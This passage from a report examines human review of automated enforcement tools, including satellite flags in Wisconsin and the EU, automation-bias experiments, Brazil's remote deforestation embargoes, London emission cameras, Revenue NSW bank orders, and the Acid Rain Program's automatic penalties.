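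The department wanted to find clear violations. Its staff reviewed 533 images and investigated 123 flags to find 11 violations, or about 11 investigations per violation. Ben Uvaas, the employee who screened the flags, told Undark, "I just don't think the juice is worth the squeeze." But some staff thought that farmers might be more careful if they knew about the satellites, and that repeating the exercise every three to five years could usefully remind large farms of the rules.

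ELPC also wanted to know how much manure ends up on snow, whoever put it there. "The water doesn't know or care where the poo came from," its lawyer Katie Garvey said. The group could use even lawful cases to argue for stricter rules, so the department's 53 lawful cases would have been useful evidence for ELPC, although they counted as wasted effort for an agency looking for violations.

Both views are reasonable given each organisation's purpose. The department's view is hard to assess because nobody measured what else its staff could have done with the time. Complaints normally reveal one or two such violations a year according to the paper, or two or three according to Uvaas, so the trial found at least three times as many as usual. Uvaas attributed this partly to the hours staff spent looking. A fair test would compare the violations staff find by checking satellite flags with those they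 find in the same number of hours by other means, such as unannounced visits.

The department may have to review such flags anyway. Uvaas told Wisconsin Watch that cheap satellite images could "swamp" the department with complaints from the public, perhaps thousands. An outside group would then choose the model and the threshold, and the department would have to do the desk review.

### Satellite checks on European farm payments

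The European Union has a much larger system, which handles uncertain images differently. The EU pays farmers for the land they farm if they meet certain conditions, some of them environmental. Officials used to check compliance mostly by visiting farms. They made about 900,000 on-the-spot checks a year, covering only about 5 percent of applicants, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU Auditors look at new imaging technologies for monitoring the CAP* (2019).

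Satellite monitoring has been compulsory since January 2023, with some time for countries to phase it in. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1173* (2022), it covers every application for payments based on land area. Software analyses images from the EU's Sentinel satellites to detect, for example, buildings on supposed farmland or permanent grassland converted to crops. *Farmers under scrutiny by the eye in the sky*, in the Irish Examiner, says the images are sometimes misleading.

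When the software finds that a parcel fails a condition, the authorities must tell the farmer, who can correct or withdraw that part of the application or send further evidence. The farmer must do this by a national deadline, which falls at least 15 days before the first payment. The European Commission reasoned that sanctions aren't needed as a deterrent when the system checks everyone, so farmers can fix most mistakes without a penalty.

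Countries have more freedom with cases that the images can't settle, which the regulation calls "non-conclusively monitored". They can analyse the parcel again with better data, such as location-tagged photos, or send an inspector. They can also tell the farmer about the uncertain result, but are not required to. The regulation does not require an official to examine every unclear case, so the farmer may well be the first person to look at one.

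Farmers know their fields better than any official and have good reason to object to a wrong flag. But they have no reason to report an error that leads to a larger payment, so review by farmers mostly corrects errors that would reduce their payments. It also takes up their time. Under the original 2022 rules, if only a geotagged photo could settle a question and the farmer didn't send one, the authorities had to treat the condition as not met. After farmers protested, national representatives backed a proposal in July 2024 to make the photos optional for member states, according to Agence Europe's *Aid controls, EU simplifies rules on geo-tagged photos*.

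The EU has a better safeguard against errors that nobody reports. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1172* (2022) requires each country to check a representative sample of parcels every year, either on site or with images good enough to be conclusive. The sample includes parcels that the software approved, so it can reveal missed violations as well as wrong flags. Wisconsin had nothing comparable. Countries must propose remedies for any deficiencies, and the Commission must demand an action plan if the same serious deficiencies continue for a second year without improvement.

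The assessment is less useful for judging the human reviewers. It adds up the hectares affected by wrong decisions, whether or not those decisions came from the satellite system, so the total alone doesn't show whether the software or an official made the mistake. The countries report to the Commission, and the results do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how often the system is wrong or how often a person corrects it.

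The EU's auditors have not filled that gap. The European Court of Auditors (2020) found that 15 paying agencies in five countries were using Sentinel data in 2019, when doing so was still voluntary. It also found slower progress in using the technology to monitor environmental and climate requirements than to check basic payments. The audit mainly covered how widely agencies had adopted the technology, and it came three years before the compulsory system.

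In 2026 the EU limited the annual assessment of the monitoring system to conditions that the system can monitor, in order to reduce farm visits and paperwork (European Commission, 2026). The change is easier for farmers, but inspectors visiting the sampled parcels no longer have to check the conditions that satellites can't detect.

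## Why reviewers defer to machines, and when they do not

Wisconsin's reviewers rejected 77 percent of the satellite flags they received. Critics of human review usually fear instead that people will approve whatever the machine produces. Some, such as Green (2022) in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubt that people can reliably oversee algorithms at all. In many psychology experiments, people followed a machine that was plainly wrong. Psychologists have also found people ignoring good advice and, less often, correcting bad advice. No published experiment appears to have tested this on environmental inspectors or permit writers, so the evidence comes from students, pilots, police officers, child welfare workers and others.

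### Two errors in a flight simulator

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong output, such as approving a fine for a violation that never happened. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the software did not flag it, as when nobody reads an unflagged plant's reports.

The classic experiment is *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the plane passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do, while the other half had only the map and gauges. The researchers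 warned the first group that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions about another six.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the map or gauges would have shown them the mistake, and almost a quarter followed all six.

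The trade magazine Aviation Today wrote that the gap between the groups should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design (*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000). But the aid also helped on the 88 events it handled correctly, where students with the aid responded correctly to 83 on average and those without it to 72. Over all 100 events, the scores were about 89 and 84. The aid is worth having if every event matters equally, but probably not if the six it misses are the most dangerous ones.

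### Why people stop checking

One proposed cause is workload, because checking takes attention that people need for other things. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research indicating that complex tasks and time pressure may increase reliance on software. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on algorithms and organisational responsibility, cites evidence that automation bias falls when people have less to keep in mind. But workload can't be the whole explanation. The students in Skitka's study found the task equally hard with and without the aid, and those who had it were no better with the joystick, so they don't seem to have used the attention they saved for anything else.

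A machine's good record can also make checking seem pointless. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research finding that people make more of these errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. But people can over-rely on a machine without overrating it. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent, and they still followed most of its bad instructions.

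People may also check less when someone or something else seems to be responsible. Students who said that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Skitka then tested whether a second person would help by having 144 students work either alone or in pairs, with both partners responsible for monitoring. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors, which is discouraging for any agency that relies on a second signature.

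Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) found that professional pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. But when the researchers tried to make pilots more accountable, performance did not change significantly. Perhaps conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. If so, printing an official's name on a penalty notice won't necessarily make that official read the file.

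Finally, disagreeing can take more work than agreeing. A reviewer may be able to accept a flag with one click but need written reasons or a supervisor's approval to reject it. Reviewers may also accept a flag because they fear the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. In one of Skitka's written scenarios, a computer and a set of gauges gave conflicting readings on whether a nuclear reactor was overheating. When wrongly leaving the reactor running could release radioactivity, people leaned towards shutting it down, whichever source indicated overheating and however reliable that source was. Reviewers might similarly lean towards accepting a flag about toxic waste near a school.

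The scenarios also help explain the errors people make in the simulator. When people saw the computer's advice and the gauge readings side by side, with the reliability of each, they showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people usually make commission errors because they don't look for other evidence, not because they look at it and trust the machine more. Later experiments suggest that both happen, and that some people look at contradictory information without taking it in.

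### Advice that fits what officials already think

Government decisions differ from simulated flights because officials often have opinions about the people involved. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 to 1,345 participants each. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert in any of the three experiments, so the study found no special deference to machines.

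Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. In their second experiment, which varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment could not separate the scandal's effect from other differences between the civil servants and the citizens in the earlier experiments.

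These experiments found no automation bias, but they tested only whether people deferred more to a machine than to a human expert. People who followed both uncritically would have produced the same result, and uncritical review can leave a company wrongly fined whether the advice came from a computer or a consultant. It is more reassuring that participants tended to override the advice when the evidence contradicted it.

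Police officers also favour advice they already agree with. *'Just like I thought'* (2023) contrasts automation bias with confirmation bias, the tendency to stick to a conclusion one already prefers. According to the study's abstract, Dutch officers in an experiment with a realistic mock crime-prediction system trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Such officers might catch an obviously wrong recommendation, but a correct one would do little to change a mistaken intuition.

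Overrides can be selective too. After Kentucky introduced bail recommendations based on risk scores, judges overrode them to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants more often than on comparable white defendants, according to a study summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes a case in which people reduced a disparity. At a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation, but workers narrowed it to 9 percent.

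An environmental reviewer could similarly judge flags by a company's reputation, accepting every flag against a firm known to be careless and explaining away those against a respected one. The overall override rate might still look normal.

### A faulty score at a child welfare hotline

The Pennsylvania hotline also provides some of the best evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes. Hotline workers in Allegheny County decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced software that scored most reports from 1 to 20 using government records about the people involved. If the software predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the investigation mandatory. Workers could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

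A technical fault then caused the software to miscalculate some scores, usually by a little but sometimes by a lot. It would be unethical to cause such errors deliberately for an experiment. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what they had done, using 11,802 reports from before and after the software's introduction.

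Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those mislabelled as mandatory. They were much better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They seem to have had good reasons, since more than half of the underscored cases they investigated in this range led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15 percent of the others.

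De-Arteaga and colleagues think several things made this possible:

- Workers had the information from the call itself, which the software did not use.
- They could open the county's original records, which were correct even when the software had misread them.
- They had time to look at those records.
- They had learned to make these decisions before the software existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without a score.

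The software did not explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

The study has limits. Workers still investigated most of the cases that were mistakenly labelled mandatory, although many of these were probably close to the threshold and may have deserved investigation. Except at the very top of the scale, workers showed no clear sign of correcting scores that were too high, so they were better at avoiding omission errors than commission errors. The researchers generally treated the corrected score as the right answer, so the study shows that workers noticed bad data, which is easier than noticing a bad prediction made from good data. The list of reasons is an informed guess, because nobody varied the working conditions.

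### Expertise, training and explanations

If experience and training helped the hotline workers, they might help other reviewers. Skitka's experiment with pairs also compared three kinds of training. Telling students that they *must* verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce their errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced how many of the six wrong instructions students followed, from 3.84 to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors.

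Kahn and colleagues studied people with much more training. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had a few seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. They then received advice they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

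In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of all trials and cadets in 3.9 percent, including trials in which the advice was right. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 18 and 8 percent after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. The cadets showed less automation bias but no less algorithm aversion, since both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent of all trials.

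Kahn and colleagues think military education explains the difference, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The two groups answered three years apart, during which AI became far more familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent correct in the practice rounds, while the public got 52 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. People who are practically guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice questions measure ability only roughly. The design also could not test omission errors.

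Lee and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with experienced staff making real decisions. Admissions officers at a selective US university reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers had built two models with similar accuracy and randomly chose which one's score the officers saw. The experiment tested whether an essentially arbitrary difference between models affects who gets in. It didn't test what happens when people learn that a prediction is uncertain, because officers saw only one score and did not know which model had produced it.

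The models gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants. For these applicants, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues say the data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. Only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, so an effect of one point would still improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The result makes it unlikely that officers simply followed the score, but it doesn't show whether they weighed it sensibly or ignored it.

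There is only weak evidence for explanations, a popular remedy for deference. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 members of the public to make mock parole decisions. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation and some with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers made up the recommendations so that half of them were wrong. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9 percent of the time without the chart and 56.6 percent with it, a difference that was not significant. They would have agreed about half the time if they had ignored the AI, so it had some influence with or without the chart. Their accuracy was about 60 percent in all three conditions.

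Chance alone could produce nearly all of the paper's main finding, that decisions became fairer. The average gap in accuracy between Black and white parole candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points when participants worked alone to 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the chart. But each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and gaps based on fewer decisions are larger by chance. An unbiased person who is right 60 percent of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points with those numbers of decisions. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers made no significant difference, but the study is still not good evidence that the chart worked.

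### When the combination beats the better of the two

Most of these experiments ask whether people correct a machine. An agency also needs to know whether the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

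g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

A *g* of 0.5 means the combination did better by half a standard deviation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026, the new analysis covered 420 papers.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
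| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| The same, when people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | Not reported |
| The same, when the AI alone beats people | −0.54 | Not reported |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The analyses agree on this even though they share almost no studies. However, only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 version include the AI's performance alone, which is required for the second row.

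The last two rows are the most useful for an agency. One experiment in the 2024 analysis used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the combination 69 percent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI and when to overrule it.

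The type of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone at choosing between fixed options (−0.27), as a reviewer does when accepting or dismissing a flag. They did slightly better at creating content (+0.19), but the gain was not statistically significant. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results apply quite directly to human review.

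The two analyses differ on whether AI explanations help. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more when the AI gave explanations than when it did not, but other features of those experiments may account for this. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish causes, and individual results vary so much in both analyses that an average can't predict how any particular system will perform.

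### What carries over to environmental staff

The closest environmental studies, in Wisconsin and Peru, leave the main question open because neither tested whether staff would notice deliberately wrong outputs. The proposed trial with Clean Air Act inspectors would at least measure whether they follow a model's scores.

The meta-analysis suggests that whether review helps depends on the task. In Wisconsin, the model narrowed down the images and people told manure from hedges. Each did the part it was good at, so it isn't surprising that review helped. Choosing hazardous waste sites is different, because the model did better than EPA's staff. If staff can freely replace the model's choices with their own, they may well do worse than the model alone, as the restaurant inspectors did.

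Environmental staff are usually experts, which should help them catch a machine's mistakes, but experts can still be misled. Wrong suggestions from software have made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The hotline workers had also learned their job without a score, and that kind of expertise may not last. A new inspector who has always worked from a ranked list may never develop an independent sense of which sites are risky.

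Inspectors can visit the site, an advantage that most people in these experiments lacked. Like the gauges in the simulator and the phone call at the hotline, a visit provides evidence that doesn't depend on the software, and inspectors can hardly avoid looking at it. This should protect against commission errors, at least when the visit comes before any penalty. Desk reviewers have less protection, especially if they see only a score and a summary and have little to check them against.

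Visits do not prevent omission errors. The hotline workers considered every call, so they could catch scores that were too low, but nobody at an environmental agency considers every site. In the earlier example of 500,000 records, a reviewer would have to read nearly 5,000 randomly chosen unflagged records to find one violation that the tool had missed. Even with every gauge in front of them, Skitka's students missed two-fifths of the events that the aid failed to announce.

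The rarity of real violations also affects how reviewers treat flags. In Wisconsin, staff confirmed manure for only 12 percent of the flags, so a reviewer who dismissed all of them without looking would have been right up to 88 percent of the time. People who repeatedly see a machine make mistakes tend to stop relying on it, which would lead reviewers to dismiss more real violations. For tools like this, such algorithm aversion is probably a bigger danger than automation bias.

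Commission errors, in which a reviewer accepts a wrong output, are a more serious risk when the software is nearly always right. A program that compares a plant's own pollution reports with its permit limits may make very few mistakes. When it does make one, such as reading the wrong unit or using an expired permit, the mistake may not be visible on the notice it produces. An official who has approved several hundred correct notices has little reason to open the file behind the next one.

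## Issuing penalties and orders in large numbers

When software produces sanctions instead of flags, a mistake that the official misses lasts until the recipient notices it and finds the time to object. A company that ignores a wrong penalty notice still owes the money, whereas a wrong flag has no effect on the company if the agency ignores it.

The official's task changes too. Wisconsin's desk reviewers looked at a satellite image and decided what it showed, but an official who approves penalties gets a finished document that names the offender, the rule and the amount, often in a batch with many others.

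### How much time each case gets

A simple formula gives the most time that reviewers could spend on each case:

minutes per case = (number of reviewers × minutes each one works) / number of cases

IBAMA, Brazil's federal environmental agency, issues embargoes, which are orders to stop using illegally cleared land. It issues about 4,000 a year in the Amazon, roughly half of them without visiting the site, according to Mongabay's *Brazil bill aims to ban satellite tool used to slow Amazon deforestation* (2026). An agent in the field issues two a day on average, while an agent at a computer can issue up to ten.

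The other agency is Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and debts for the Australian state of New South Wales. It can order a bank to hand over money from the account of someone with unpaid fines. The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) reports 6,905 of these orders in 2010–11 and 1,517,748 in 2017–18, when the average was about 4,200 a day. Software sent most of them without anyone's approval, but the agency later had an officer approve each day's batch. The table assumes the officer spent a full eight-hour day on a batch of that size.

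| Type of order | Orders per person per day | Time per order |
|---|---|---|
| IBAMA embargo, in the field | 2 | 4 hours, perhaps including travel |
| IBAMA embargo, remote | Up to 10 | At least 48 minutes |
| Revenue NSW bank order, at the 2017–18 volume | About 4,200 | 7 seconds |

An unpaid fine is simpler than a land dispute and should take less time to check, but seven seconds is hardly enough time to open the file. To spend 48 minutes on each order, Revenue NSW would have needed about 760 full-time staff, slightly more than the 750 inspectors IBAMA has for the whole of Brazil.

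### Brazil's remote embargoes

IBAMA starts with satellite maps of deforestation, mostly from PRODES, a government programme in which specialists interpret the images by eye. Staff then look for a permit to clear the land and check the rural land register, where landholders declare their own boundaries. If they find no permit, IBAMA can impose the embargo immediately. The landholder can no longer use the cleared area, banks refuse loans, and slaughterhouses and grain traders may stop buying from the property.

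Since 2024, a decree has also let IBAMA embargo many plots in a single act if they involve the same type of violation. The agency groups the plots by municipality and publishes a notice in the official gazette. By December 2025, such notices covered 3,830 registered properties in five Amazon states, according to figures attached to *Ofício nº 32/2026/MMA* (2026), a letter from the environment ministry to the Senate. IBAMA's account describes the databases in detail, but not who examines each plot or how long that takes. The estimate of 48 minutes may therefore not apply to these collective embargoes.

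IBAMA defends the method by citing a study in which PRODES was 94.5 percent accurate overall and wrongly marked land as deforested 1.5 percent of the time. If that rate applied to properties, about 57 of the 3,830 would be mistakes. But the study covered the state of Mato Grosso in 2014, and only 28 of the embargoed properties are there. It also measured whether trees had disappeared, not whether someone had a permit to cut them down. About 90 percent of clearing in the Amazon is illegal, so IBAMA has to identify the other 10 percent by checking permits. It checked a national permit database and names the state databases it consulted in Amazonas, Mato Grosso and Pará, but it names none in Acre or Rondônia, where nearly half of the embargoed properties are.

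A landholder can object only after the embargo takes effect, by showing that the clearing was legal or that the boundaries are wrong. IBAMA argues that this is fair because an embargo is a precaution and not a punishment. It applies to the land, even if the current owner inherited the damage, while the agency investigates individuals before fining them. The distinction matters because satellite images can't show who felled the trees, which is why Brazil's federal prosecution service, the MPF, dropped a police inquiry in Amazonas.

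Giving notice through the gazette is harder to defend. Brazilian law allows it only when the people affected are unknown, not yet determined or without a fixed address, and IBAMA says such cases are common in the Amazon. But IBAMA counted the embargoes by registered property, so somebody had declared each one. The declaration may be false or out of date, but the agency could at least have tried to contact that person.

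There is a good argument for acting first. Offenders usually pay less than 5 percent of the value of their fines, an official of the environmental agents' association told Mongabay, whereas an embargo hurts them immediately. Remote embargoes are also cheaper, at 3.54 reais per hectare compared with about 50 in the field. Amazon deforestation has halved since the start of 2023, and supporters give embargoes much of the credit, although the government changed other policies in the same period.

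Landholders have gone to court, with limited success so far. In October 2025, a Supreme Court justice suspended 22 cases against the embargoes. A second order in November also suspended the effects of any rulings in those cases. It allowed IBAMA to continue as long as each person gets a chance to respond, which may come after the embargo. These orders were provisional and did not settle whether collective embargoes are lawful. In the meantime, the landholders in those cases had to rely on IBAMA to correct its own mistakes.

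Congress is considering a bill that would require IBAMA to notify landholders and give them a reasonable time to respond before it embargoes land on the basis of remote detection. According to Correio Braziliense (2026), the bill's rapporteur in the lower house, Marussa Boldrin, said farmers wake up to find their properties embargoed without an inspection or a chance to defend themselves. Environmentalist members replied that remote sensing detects over 90 percent of deforestation. The bill reached the Senate in June 2026 and went to a committee rapporteur in August, as the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2564, de 2025* (2025) records.

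IBAMA warns that advance notice would give offenders time to remove the timber and plant pasture. This is a serious objection when clearing is still under way. It is weaker for embargoes based on PRODES, because PRODES maps deforestation once a year and the trees may have been gone for months. In those cases, a short notice period would let landholders produce missing permits with fairly little harm to the forest.

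A separate bill, which a Senate committee approved in November 2026, would require human supervision of decisions with legal effects when agencies use AI to protect the environment, according to Senado Notícias' *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental* (2026). IBAMA could probably say it already complies, since people interpret the images and check for permits. The landholders complain that nobody asks them first, and more supervision inside the agency would not change that.

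### Emission zone cameras in London

London's Ultra Low Emission Zone has covered every borough since August 2023. Drivers of older, more polluting cars pay £12.50 a day. Cameras read the number plates, and software compares them with vehicle records and payments. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the zone, has said it checks the images manually before it sends a penalty notice.

Such a check can catch a misread plate, for example if the photo shows a red van and the records describe a blue car. But a photo can't show a car's emission standard or whether a criminal has copied the plate from another car of the same model and colour. To catch these errors, TfL depends on its records or on the driver's objection.

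A driver with a good case may still decide not to object. When the zone expanded, the penalty was £180, or £90 if the driver paid within 14 days. A driver who appeals to the independent tribunal and loses generally owes the full amount. Ignoring the time it takes, appealing is cheaper on average than paying the £90 only if the driver has a better than even chance of winning. The number of successful appeals therefore understates the number of wrong notices.

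The best-known dispute about the zone concerns how TfL obtained the addresses of drivers from the EU. In January 2024, the *Guardian* reported that five EU countries had accused TfL of obtaining their citizens' names and addresses illegally to send them fines. Drivers in the EU had received more than 320,000 penalties since 2021. TfL said that its contractor had to follow data protection law. A person reviewing the photos could have confirmed every plate without learning whether TfL had a right to use the driver's address.

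### Adding an officer to an automated order

The orders to banks in New South Wales are the closest documented test of adding human approval to an automated sanction, although they are not environmental. From January 2016, software used rules written by staff to select people with overdue fines, and each night it sent the banks a file with thousands of names. These people had received at least three notices about the fine, but no warning of the order. Some discovered it when they could not pay for groceries.

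In December 2018, the NSW Ombudsman suggested that Revenue NSW get legal advice on whether it could automate the orders. Revenue NSW instead added an approval step in March 2019, which it believed made legal advice unnecessary.

The software now produced one report for the whole batch, with traffic-light indicators and a spreadsheet. One green light meant that everyone on the list was over 18 and under 70, and another meant that none of them was known to be dead. If all the lights were green, the officer approved the entire batch. If any light was red, staff removed the affected person for a manual check and ran the report again.

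This step was weak because the software had already applied the same rules when it chose the names, so the lights should always have been green, and they almost always were. A red light could expose a programming error, but the check could not detect wrong or incomplete records. The NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* (2021) called the arrangement "human-in-the-loop". The term is accurate in that no order went out without approval, but the officer approved a list of names rather than reviewing each case.

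The legal doubt came from the word "satisfied" in the state's Fines Act. The agency may issue an order only if the responsible official is "satisfied" that the law authorises enforcement against that person. Lawyers for both sides agreed that software can't be satisfied of anything and that an officer may not approve its output without considering it, but they disagreed about what else the officer had to do.

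James Emmett, a barrister who advised the Ombudsman with colleagues, wanted evidence that officers understood the limits of their information and had considered alternatives, such as seizing property. He thought officers could leave files unread only if they had good reason to think the contents would not change their minds. The state's Solicitor General, advising Revenue NSW, thought the Act required much less and let officers approve orders in batches of any size without opening the files, but warned that a court might find it "artificial" to suppose that one person could think about thousands of debtors at once.

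The Ombudsman followed the Solicitor General where the two disagreed, and reached a different conclusion about each version of the system for collecting fines.

| Period | What the officer did | The Ombudsman's finding |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to March 2019 | Nothing; the software issued the orders | Contrary to law |
| March 2019 to March 2022 | Approved a batch after looking at the traffic lights | Wrong, because the system neither gave officers a clear and complete basis for their decisions nor fully recorded them |
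| From March 2022 | Approved a batch after reading an explanation of the lights and ticking a box | No adverse finding |

The Ombudsman did not decide whether the orders in the middle period were lawful. Revenue NSW said that its officers were trained and understood what they were approving, and no officer had testified to approving batches without thought. Human review is generally hard to test after the event because the agency has nearly all the evidence, and a record of approvals looks the same whether or not anyone was paying attention.

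The 2022 changes improved the report more than the review itself. They gave officers a written explanation and a reminder that they could choose another kind of enforcement, but did not require them to open any files or require smaller batches. The ticked box mainly helps the agency. According to the Solicitor General, a court would probably infer from it that the officer had read and understood the report, and a debtor would have to prove otherwise. Few debtors are likely to try, because the Fines Act gives no right of appeal against an order, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Appendices*, and someone who won in court would still owe the fine.

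The Ombudsman also found the Solicitor General's argument circular. The Solicitor General had reasoned that the Act could hardly require officers to examine alternatives in every case, partly because they have so many cases. But Parliament passed the Act in 1996, when staff issued orders by hand. Officers have so many cases because the agency automated the process, so the number of cases is weak evidence of what Parliament intended.

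Better rules probably did more for debtors than the approval step. Complaints about the orders fell from 214 in 2015–16 to 96 in 2017–18, even though Revenue NSW was then issuing about 1.5 million orders a year. In August 2016, it began telling banks to leave a minimum amount in each account, initially A$447.70. In September 2018, it added a model that excludes people likely to be in hardship. The Ombudsman thinks these two changes probably caused the decline. Complaints fell further after the approval step began, but the agency also suspended the system for long periods from March 2020, so the figures can't isolate the step's effect.

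An officer could review a batch properly without reading all of it. If the officer read 60 randomly chosen files and found no mistakes, the agency could be fairly confident that fewer than one order in 20 was wrong. At the 2017–18 volume, up to 200 people a day could still receive wrong orders, but the agency would have evidence about the files, which the traffic lights never provided.

The Ombudsman recommended a different improvement: finding any objections that debtors had already sent in and making sure an officer reads them before issuing an order. The NSW Government says Revenue NSW committed to carrying out all the recommendations. However, iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk* reports that a later audit found the agency had not revisited its risk assessments for the system since 2023.

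### A penalty that needs no approval

The US Acid Rain Program uses an automatic penalty and very little case-by-case review. Congress created the program in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power plants. Each plant must hold one allowance for every ton it emits in a year, and plants can buy and sell allowances. Monitors in the smokestacks take a reading at least every 15 minutes, and the plants report hourly figures to EPA.

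After the end of the year, EPA compares each plant's emissions with its allowances. The penalty for a shortfall is:

penalty = tons emitted without an allowance × penalty per ton

Congress set the rate at $2,000 per ton in 1990 and linked it to inflation. At the original rate, a plant 100 tons short would owe $200,000. It would also lose 100 allowances from a later year to offset the extra pollution. The statute makes the money due "without demand", so the plant owes it even if EPA never sends a notice.

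No official has to decide whether the plant had a good excuse or how much it should pay. People make the difficult decisions in advance, when they set the limits, write the formula and specify how to test the monitors. If a monitor breaks, the rules require the plant to fill the gap in its data with estimates. These become less favourable the more often the monitor is out of service, so the plant gains nothing by letting it fail.

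This arrangement provides most of what accountability requires. A named representative certifies each plant's data and can face penalties for false statements. A plant can dispute the figures, and EPA can audit the monitors. EPA also publishes the emissions and allowances, so anyone can repeat the subtraction that justifies a penalty. Neighbours can see the same numbers as the company, which is rare in enforcement.

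Compliance has been close to complete, but the automatic penalty is only part of the reason. Allowances usually cost far less than the penalty, so plants had an obvious reason to buy enough of them. The programme also covers large plants that can afford expensive monitors, and its rule is based on total tons rather than the harm to a particular town.

Clear rules and reliable measurement can therefore replace case-by-case review, but only if the measurement establishes everything that matters legally. In the Acid Rain Program, it nearly does. An embargo in Brazil also depends on whether the landholder had a permit, which satellites can't show. In New South Wales, the size of the debt and the due date were clear enough, but the original rules didn't ensure that a person would have any money left for food. An officer reading files might have noticed that problem in individual cases, but the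 minimum balance addressed it for everyone.

### EPA's plan to draft enforcement actions with AI

Unlike a smokestack monitor, EPA's planned lead paint tool would use AI to draft enforcement actions as well as look for violations, according to National Law Review. The agency describes the final determination as "inherently a government function". There is no record yet of how officials handle the tool's drafts.

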